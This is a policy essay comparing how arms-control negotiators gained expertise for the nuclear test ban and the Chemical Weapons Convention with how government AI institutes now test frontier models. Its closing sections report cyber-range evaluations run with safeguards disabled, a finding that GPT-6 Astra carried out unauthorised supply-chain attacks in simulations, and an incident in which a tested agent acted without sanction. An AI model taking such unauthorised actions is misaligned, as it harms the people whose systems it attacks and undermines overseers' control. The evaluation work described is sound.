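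India opposed the draft Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date, and it objected to a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect unless India ratified it. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then submitted the same text to the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

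This manoeuvre depended mostly on diplomats who knew the rules of both bodies and could gather enough support, and little on seismology. But the diplomats also needed a finished text to move. If delegations had still been arguing over the number and type of stations, as they were in 1960, Australia would probably have had nothing to put to a vote.

### A working system without a treaty in force

The vote adopted the treaty but could not bring it into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. At the end of 2008, nine of them had not ratified. Indonesia did so in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number back to nine. The other eight are the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Until all nine ratify, no state can demand an on-site inspection under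 the treaty.

The monitoring network operates anyway, and more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities were working in 2025, according to the Japan Geoscience Union (JpGU). Called the International Monitoring System, it records seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The seismic part follows the design that the scientists drew up in 1978 and revised after their trials. In 2006, when the system was about 60% complete, some 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, and the network has since detected the five later tests.

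States without nuclear weapons now receive data from this network directly, instead of waiting for Washington or Moscow to announce what happened. The staff in Vienna process the data, but the treaty leaves each member to judge whether an event was a violation. Norway's parliament assigned NORSAR to advise the Norwegian government, and after each North Korean test NORSAR provided details that the Vienna staff have no mandate to supply. A government with no seismologists has the same right to the data as Norway but has to rely on others to interpret them.

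## How did chemical weapons negotiators use industry's knowledge without following its lead?

Nobody can reliably tell from a distance whether a chemical factory is making pesticide or nerve gas, whereas a seismic station in Norway could record a nuclear test in Kazakhstan. Inspectors would therefore have to enter private plants to verify a ban on chemical weapons. The companies' own employees understood those plants best, so governments needed the companies' help to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of these weapons. The convention opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states.

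### Why the treaty needed companies

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned using poison gas in war, but not making or storing it. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UN research institute's guide to the negotiations, explains why a ban on production was so hard to verify. Some chemicals used in products such as pesticides can also be used in weapons. A modern plant could often switch quickly from civil to military production, and thousands of plants might need monitoring. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job. Greco (1991) points out in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that they tracked only three materials, all radioactive, while chemical inspectors would need a range of sophisticated equipment to look for a very large number of substances.

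In 1985 Sweden suggested sorting chemicals by the risk they posed to the treaty. Negotiators turned this idea into three lists, called schedules, based on how toxic each chemical was, how useful it was for weapons and how much civil industry needed it. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War and that companies now use in large amounts to make plastics. Strict controls on phosgene would disrupt ordinary business, but weak ones would leave a route to a weapon. To set sensible controls, negotiators had to know who made each chemical, how much they made and what their customers did with it.

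Companies were wary of inspectors because a visit could reveal production plans, process designs and customers' names. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that they had little experience of such treaties because arms control had seldom affected private industry directly. They also joined the discussion late. In August 1987 the Soviet Union dropped its long opposition to inspections that a suspected state could not refuse, and a treaty began to look possible. Two months later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of US chemical manufacturing, announced its support. It asked for business secrets to be protected and opposed adding to the checks on civil production already in the draft.

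### Finland's Blue Books

Negotiators could learn how to detect chemical agents without relying on companies, because a Finnish research project begun in 1973 published its results openly. The University of Helsinki describes the project as the first research of its type outside the military. Its 22 reports, known as the Blue Books, came out at the Geneva negotiations between 1977 and 1994, according to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*, a page from the institute that grew out of the project. A Finnish scientist, Dr Rautio, introduced the thirteenth to delegates in 1988 (Conference on Disarmament, 1988). An earlier volume that year set out standard operating procedures so that laboratories in different countries could analyse a sample in the same way.

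Laboratories can follow the same procedure and still get different results. In a round-robin test, several laboratories analyse comparable samples and compare their results. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (1992) introduced a report on one such test, which used samples that imitated those from a military site.

Finland's influence is easier to see in the treaty's laboratories than in any one clause. The Finnish procedures were meant to be the basis for accrediting the laboratories that analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, according to the OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*. In 1994 the project became VERIFIN, a university institute funded mainly by Finland's foreign ministry. Finland's foreign minister,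 Tuomioja (2013), noted in *VERIFIN at forty* that VERIFIN was one of the four laboratories that analysed the samples UN investigators brought back from Syria in 2013.

### The Canberra conference

In the 1980s the chemical weapons talks stalled over how to separate weapons chemicals from industrial ones and how to verify a ban, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. Australia invited governments and companies to Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989 to break the deadlock. Sixty-six states attended, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that the industry delegates represented 95% of the world's chemical producers.

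Australia and the United States had first proposed a meeting about trade in chemicals that could go into weapons. Many developing countries saw export controls as a way of holding back their own industries, and some might have stayed away. Australia changed the meeting's topic to the treaty itself.

The delegates discussed inspections, business secrets, the destruction of old stockpiles and the organisation that would run the treaty. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections, but in Canberra they jointly promised, for the first time, to work with governments towards a complete ban. They also planned a forum in Geneva that would include companies from outside the industrialised countries.

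The Canberra conference's main effect was political. After the joint promise, a government could less easily blame its chemical industry for its own reluctance. The conference settled no disputed clauses, but it did encourage governments to prepare early. Australia announced there that it would set up a national authority to run the treaty at home, as the convention later required of every member. By February 1992 this office had surveyed Australia's chemical industry. The next month Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, gave the Geneva conference a complete draft treaty to help it finish that year, much as Australia would do for the test ban in 1996.

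### Trial inspections

A Canadian study of a possible international inspectorate found that its staffing and funding needs were very hard to estimate without trial inspections (Canada, 1987). Australia had already reported on a trial in the chemical industry in June 1986, according to the online archive CBW Events. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported that by March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had carried out mock inspections of their own chemical plants. Governments wanted to practise checking whether a plant was making chemicals for weapons, and to get companies used to official visitors.

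The hardest procedure to design was the challenge inspection, which one state could demand on another's territory at short notice. Governments feared that inspectors would learn military secrets as well as companies' commercial ones. Britain ran four trials at its own military sites using "random selective access", in which inspectors see only some parts of a site but the host does not choose which. It concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning secrets, even where the host stored nuclear weapons.

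A simple example shows why partial access can work. Suppose a site has 50 similar buildings, five of which hold banned weapons, and inspectors enter ten at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

so they would find at least one about 69% of the time. If only one building held weapons, their chance would fall to 20%.

East Germany proposed a different method, in which inspectors would start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if doubts remained. The United States tried this in two inspections. The Soviet Union also reported a trial challenge inspection at a military site, according to a document list from the Conference on Disarmament.

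These trials helped negotiators develop "managed access", the clearest case of a tested procedure entering the treaty. Under managed access, a state that receives a challenge inspection must let the inspectors in, but it may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random to inspect. The trials were easier than real inspections would be, though, because governments were inspecting sites in their own countries and had no reason to hide weapons.

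Trial inspections also covered ordinary industry. In February 1992 Australia reported on an inspection of a plant that either made Schedule 3 chemicals or was classed as "other relevant" (Conference on Disarmament papers list the report). At the time, negotiators were still deciding how much of civil industry inspectors should cover.

### Pugwash and the Harvard Sussex Program

Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with arms control, gave officials and experts a place to talk without committing their governments. Participants came by invitation and spoke only for themselves. Pugwash held 52 workshops on chemical and biological weapons between 1964 and 2007 (Smallwood 2007, in *10 Years of the OPCW*). One met in Geneva in March 1982, when talks between the United States and the Soviet Union were at a standstill. Pugwash (1982) blamed the standstill largely on American allegations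 of chemical warfare in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Company representatives later used a Pugwash working group to exchange views with negotiators, according to Bernauer.

The Harvard Sussex Program, a research project at two universities, published a journal on the treaty, and officials also wrote for it. In December 1990 the journal published *Inspections on Request*, in which the British delegation's technical adviser discussed how far challenge inspections should reach (Cooper, 1990).

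It is hard to connect either group with a particular clause. British Pugwash (2025) calls the workshops "instrumental" and says that the convention owed a great deal to Julian Perry Robinson, but he was a former member of its own executive committee. The Pugwash idea of a zone free of chemical weapons in Central Europe is easier to trace. A study group discussed it in the 1970s, and an international commission under Olof Palme, the Swedish politician, included it in its 1982 report. The idea reached governments this way, and the Soviet Union and its allies supported it, but most Western governments reacted badly and the zone never came about.

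### What industry won and lost

Companies got much of what they wanted on confidentiality. France proposed a separate annex on it in 1989, and negotiators accepted the idea. Inspectors may collect only the information they need, and they sign secrecy agreements. A draft system sorted information into four classes, from facts anyone could see to material that could never leave the plant.

Even on confidentiality, companies did not get everything they wanted. Greco noticed that the 1991 draft let states and the organisation's director-general decide what was confidential but did not mention proposals from companies. A company that wanted more protection had to persuade its government. Under the confidentiality annex, the OPCW is also not liable if one of its staff leaks a secret, so a company could not recover its losses from the organisation.

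Industry got less of what it wanted on which plants inspectors could visit. By 1991 many governments thought the draft covered too few plants, and Germany and Britain proposed extra inspections. CEFIC, the European industry federation, wanted these inspections to check only for secret production of Schedule 1 chemicals. Most Western governments insisted on including Schedules 2 and 3. The final treaty also covers many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

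| What the plant makes | Civil use | On-site inspection in the 1989 draft | Routine inspection in the final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin | None or very small | Yes | Yes, with strict limits on production |
| Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Small to large | Yes | Up to two visits a year per site, normally of no more than 96 hours |
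| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | Large to very large | Undecided | Up to two visits a year per site, normally of no more than 24 hours |
| Many other organic chemicals, above set amounts | Very large | Not on the lists | Up to two visits a year per site, normally of no more than 24 hours |

In return, the treaty limits how often inspectors come. For the last two groups together, the most visits a country can receive in a year is the smaller of 20 and

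3 + 0.05 × number of declared sites

A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight visits a year. The limit reaches its maximum of 20 at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites, each site would receive, on average, at most one visit every 50 years.

Companies also had to accept trade restrictions. They had asked for a treaty that protected the free exchange of chemicals, but the convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with states that have not joined it, according to ICCA, the world industry association.

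The American manufacturers later boasted that "we helped write the provisions". FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC* quotes this in support of the treaty, but a critic could reasonably take it as an admission of capture, meaning that the industry got the rules written for its own benefit. The low limit on visits is the best evidence for that view.

Governments, like companies, wanted limits on inspections. They worried about the cost, and some had secrets of their own. Managed access protected weapons laboratories as well as chemical firms. By 1991 officials in the US administration were questioning whether challenge inspections should be compulsory, mainly to protect national security. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States jointly proposed that inspectors should need the inspected state's agreement on the boundary of the site.

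The compromise was fair on balance. Companies accepted visits to far more plants than they had wanted, and governments accepted that inspectors would rarely visit most of them. Governments understood what they were giving up because they had inspected plants themselves and had chemists who could judge a sample. In the ozone talks, by contrast, they often had to rely on producers to tell them how soon substitutes would be ready, much as many governments now have to rely on what AI companies tell them about their models. It is unclear whether 20 visits a year can deter a determined cheat in a country with thousands of plants. That depends heavily on whether other states are willing to demand a challenge inspection.

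### Who has the expertise now?

The convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent scientists, who advise the OPCW's director-general. When the director-general asked how long samples from an investigation stay usable, the board reviewed the published research and sent questions to chemists at nine of the OPCW's designated laboratories.

These laboratories analyse samples from inspections and from sites of suspected chemical attacks. Any member state can nominate one. To gain and keep its designation, a laboratory must have outside accreditation and normally take a proficiency test at least once a year, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. Laboratories help run one another's tests. In the latest round, a South Korean laboratory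 prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped mark the results (OPCW (2026)). Participants have only 15 days from opening the first samples to report their results, according to a scientist at Britain's laboratory in Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, such as soil and water, in 24 states, up from 22 in 18 states in 2019 (OPCW 2019). But four of the 29 were suspended. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, have published grades below the standard. If these are the suspended ones, only 21 states have a laboratory that can currently receive samples. India is among them because it has a second laboratory in good standing.

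| What a state might have | States with it | States without it |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority to run the treaty at home | 192 | 1 |
| Laws that cover all the basic measures | 130 | 63 |
| A designated laboratory for environmental samples | 24 | 169 |

No African state is on the laboratory list. The OPCW designated an Algerian police laboratory in 2024, the first in Africa since 2006 (OPCW), but it is not among the 29 listed. The list does not cover the OPCW's separate scheme for biomedical samples, such as blood. A state without a laboratory has to trust other countries' chemists, and it may not know whose, because the OPCW does not publicly name the laboratories that analysed a sample. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a twinning programme that pairs laboratories so that staff from one can train at the other.

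National authorities collect companies' declarations and deal with inspectors. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security does part of this work. It aims to show that the country is complying while protecting business secrets and keeping companies' costs low, so a government agency still defends industry's concerns.

Almost every state has a national authority, but many authorities have little law to enforce. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 36 states whose laws cover only some of the basic measures, such as penalties and controls on listed chemicals. Another 27 have passed no such law or have not reported one, and only nine of those answered the OPCW's latest request for information. Some governments blamed a lack of people and technical expertise, staff turnover and poor record-keeping. The number of states with complete laws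 had risen by two in a year (OPCW, 2025), and at that pace the other 63 would need more than 30 years to catch up.

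## What can government AI institutes do today?

Government AI institutes are the closest equivalent in AI to the laboratories designated under the chemical weapons treaty. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including Canada's and Australia's, have since created similar ones. No treaty sets a common standard for these institutes or requires annual tests of their work, so they differ far more than the laboratories do. Britain's institute can test the most capable models but cannot make a company hand one over. The EU's AI Office can demand information and seek fines, but it began enforcement with a team of 36.

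### Eleven bodies side by side

| Body | Budget | Technical staff | Legal powers over AI companies | Access to models | Role in international talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 | None | Voluntary agreements with the major companies; some pre-release access | Briefs the prime minister; preparing standards for the G20 to discuss |
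| US centre at NIST (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | – | None | Voluntary agreements with five companies; some pre-release access | Official mandate to represent US interests abroad |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's | 36-person team at the start of enforcement | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines | Backed by law; the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing two models | Part of the Commission, which often negotiates for the EU |
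| Japan | – | – | None | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic (2025) | Works under a council of ministries that includes the foreign ministry |
| South Korea | – | About 30 planned at launch | None of its own; a ministry enforces the AI law | – | Exchanges with other institutes |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its host centre (2022) | – | None | – | Exchanges with other institutes |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | None | – | Exchanges with other institutes |
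| France | Draws on its member bodies | Staff of its member bodies | None of its own | – | Steered partly by the prime minister's security secretariat |
| India | – | Staff of partner institutions | None | – | – |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | – | None | – | Exchanges with other institutes |
| China (CnAISDA) | – | Staff of its member bodies | None; other agencies regulate | Some members train their own models | Represents China in expert discussions |

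A dash means unknown. The figures for Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Korea date from when their governments set up these bodies or funded their hosts, so the figures may be out of date.

The US centre gets about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Britain's science and technology department, which houses the institute, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). A year later, HM Treasury promised another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the annual total from £60 million to £100 million.

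The AI Security Institute has used its money to hire people who have built advanced AI. It lists a chief scientist and a research director who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, and its free testing software, Inspect, had users in other countries. Recruits from AI companies know which questions to ask, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions, as industry members of the ozone treaty's technology panel did.

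The EU has gone furthest in law. On 2 August 2026 the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models became enforceable. The Commission can now examine these models itself instead of relying on their makers' descriptions, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers may still be hard to use in practice. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, received both models in September, one of them after months of negotiation. The article expresses doubt about how much such small teams can do and notes that nobody has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received. A version with stronger safeguards could look much less dangerous than the one the company uses internally.

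South Korea also has a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and gives its institute a legal basis. But the institute belongs to a public research organisation, and the science ministry enforces the law. Singapore's institute is at a university. France and India have built networks, in which existing laboratories and agencies share the work under one name. A network costs little and uses experts the state already employs, but a diplomat with an urgent question may have to find out which member can answer it.

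China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also a network. Universities and state-backed research institutes founded it in February 2025, largely to give China a voice in foreign discussions of AI safety. A separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before launch. A foreign delegation that wanted to know what Chinese officials learn from these assessments could therefore lose time by asking the association instead of the Cyberspace Administration.

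### What Britain found out for itself

The cyber tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute are the best public example of a government producing technical knowledge about advanced AI that it could otherwise get only from the developer. The institute tests models on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The institute found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

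A sceptical company or government could have dismissed that result. The builders of the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges had deliberately included a weak path, so a model that got through had only found a planted weakness. The institute also acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Its next test addressed the first of these objections with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether a model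 could find and exploit a route through such a network by itself. The testers used three OpenAI models and switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

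GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

Twelve runs are enough to be informative. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would win 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker because it has only 11 runs and excludes those that didn't finish. If the unfinished runs were going badly, the perfect score overstates its true rate. Both estimates apply only to this network, since other companies' networks have different software and different mistakes.

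The main caveats concern the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder who stayed for 15 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded, but repeating the test on a corrected network would provide better evidence. Because the safeguards were off, the results also do not show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

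Testing a model without its safeguards gives a negotiator useful but incomplete information. Safeguards can fail, and someone who steals a model's weights can remove them, so a government needs to know what the model could do without them. It also needs a separate test of how well the safeguards hold. The "12 out of 12" result does not measure the danger from the public version, and the company's experts would correct a delegate who quoted it that way.

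The institute could also check a company's claim about its own product. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest category. A model qualifies, according to OpenAI, if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

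The institute said its results supported the rating. The results bear more directly on the second criterion, because one simulated company network cannot represent "many" real critical systems. The government and the company agreed in this case, but a government that can check a company's alarming claims can also dispute its reassurances.

The test became outdated almost immediately. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said on social media that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The weakest of the three models tested never succeeded and the other two always did, so the range shows that a threshold has been crossed but gives little indication of how far beyond it the best model is. Running times still help to compare the two successful models. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two and a half months earlier.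 But the institute will need a harder network for the next generation of models. Running the model 12 times cost roughly $2,000, or around $168 a run, which almost any government could afford, but the five months of expert work are much harder to copy.

Besides its work with cyber ranges, the institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This finding concerns how the model behaves, whereas Zero Energy measured what it can do. The institute has also tracked how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading ones in cyber tests. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability.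 A negotiator who wants to restrict access to a dangerous model needs to know the gap, because it gives a rough idea of how long the restriction would be useful.

Testing dangerous models is risky. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. On 1 October the institute described the changes it had made to its security and what work remained. A government that sets up a testing team will need to budget for containing the models as well as testing them.

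All of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Constantin reports that OpenAI let the AI Security Institute test GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before the launch. No law obliged the company to supply the model or turn off its safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says it expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, Britain can't use Zero Energy to judge whether OpenAI's rivals have reached the same level.

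### The American centre

The United States gave its institute similar access but disclosed much less about it. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

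CAISI's access to models continued to grow. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. On paper, CAISI's access was at least as good as Britain's.

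In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him.

The work then began to move to other agencies. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Senator Budd's office (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide which models were capable enough for the order to cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with AI companies and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings.

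Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to object. He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the centre to keep publishing where possible. His argument was partly about competition. He said the centre's public reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had exposed security flaws and helped American firms avoid unsafe models.

The halt may not have applied equally to American and Chinese models. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. One listing isn't enough to establish a policy. But if the centre kept reporting on Chinese models after it stopped reporting on American ones, foreign governments should read its publications with that selection in mind.

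Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said the appointment was temporary from the outset, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over in the meantime. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

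In the autumn the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a news website, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

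On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the article in question, also found that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. The evidence for the new reporting line is weaker than the evidence for the vacancy or the halt in publishing, because it is anonymous and describes an informal arrangement.

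The centre was set up to serve American interests as well as to evaluate AI systems. Under its official mandate, it must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and evaluate both foreign and American systems. It must also represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If another country sought a clause requiring pre-release testing of American models, the centre could therefore oppose the clause while also supplying the evidence used in the negotiation.

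The centre's measurements may still be correct. Other governments also use their experts to advance national positions, as both sides did at the Geneva talks of 1958. But a foreign delegation would want to see how the centre had tested a model, and that has been harder since publication stopped. The US government may have lost very little, because the NSA and other agencies are measuring models in secret. Its negotiators could be better informed than before, while everyone else knows less.

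### Do the findings reach negotiators?

Few AI institutes have a clear duty to brief diplomats the way Sweden's defence research institute did during the test ban talks. Britain's AI Security Institute comes close. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

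The British route was visible in November 2026. On the 29th the institute sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, which AI Security Institute (2026) made public the next day at his request. It told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It also told him that present safety techniques had serious limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", in the words that The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and set out four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027:

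1. people can tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene;
2. developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
3. independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute may deserve only some of the credit for this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, two months before the letter arrived. He said the principles also drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne, a member of the committee, pointed out that the committee's report had set out many of the principles two weeks earlier. Burnham, who had spoken with Anthropic's Dario Amodei two days before, suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies,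 like the "embedded evaluators" Amodei wants. The idea may still be a good one, but an outsider can't tell how much of the British position came from the government's scientists and how much from the companies they test.

The institute's proposed international standards will be a better measure of its influence. The institute is due to publish them before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The standards could settle questions that the principles leave open, such as what happens under the third principle if a company refuses to let the experts in. If they do, and a G20 text includes the answers, the institute's testing skill will have changed the wording of an agreement. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries, whose delegations could then bring British evidence to negotiations.

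Britain's institute is not guaranteed to stay independent. It is part of a government department, and ministers control its budget. The institute was able to publish its warning because doing so suited a prime minister who wanted to lead on AI safety. A government trying to attract investment from an AI company might prefer to receive such a warning in private.

The American centre now has, if anything, more direct access to the negotiators than Britain's. Its mandate already gives it a role abroad, and officials who work in the White House can brief the people who decide the US position. But this closeness gives other countries less reason to trust what the centre tells them. Any institute faces this trade-off, because moving closer to ministers makes its findings more useful to its own delegation but can make them less persuasive to others. Publishing the test methods and results, as Britain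 did with Zero Energy, eases the problem because foreign experts can then judge the work for themselves.

The EU AI Office has a different advantage. It is part of the Commission, which negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention for the EU, so enforcement staff and negotiators have the same employer, though they also face the same political pressure. The Commission has agreed to trim parts of the AI Act to help European competitiveness, and the US government increasingly treats Europe's technology rules as a trade dispute. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model may have to consider how a fine would affect tariff negotiations.

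Japan's foreign ministry is on the council that oversees the institute's work, so diplomats have an official way to ask its testers questions. France's network answers in part to the secretariat that coordinates national security for the prime minister. That should help a warning reach the prime minister, but the diplomat drafting a clause may still not hear of it.

The other institutes have weaker links to diplomats. Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Korea launched theirs mainly to do research, test models and advise at home, and the institutes' regular foreign contacts are with one another. A researcher in Singapore or Seoul may help design a joint test without seeing the instructions given to their country's delegation. India's partner institutions have even weaker links to the foreign ministry. These governments could fix much of this cheaply by naming one tester whom diplomats can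 call and giving that person a security clearance and a place on the delegation.

China's association takes part in international discussions, and some of its members do serious technical work, but it is separate from the state agencies that can compel companies to submit their models. Foreign experts who meet the association may therefore learn a good deal about Chinese research on AI safety, but much less about what the government has found in Chinese companies' models or would accept in a treaty.

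## How far do governments depend on AI companies for what they know?

Britain's AI Security Institute designs its own hacking tests, but it can run them on an unreleased model only if the model's developer agrees. In 2026 the European Union waited five months to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Britain had tested before its launch. Anthropic caused part of the delay, and the US government caused another part by barring all foreigners from using the model for 18 days in June.

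### How the European Union got to test Mythos

Anthropic began its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April (Nolan, 2026). It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered the selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

The British institute's tests let officials see for themselves how much the model had improved in about a month. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the institute's simulated company network in six attempts out of ten, compared with three for the earlier version. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI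 tests* reports that the newer version also beat a second range, built around industrial control systems, which no earlier model had beaten.

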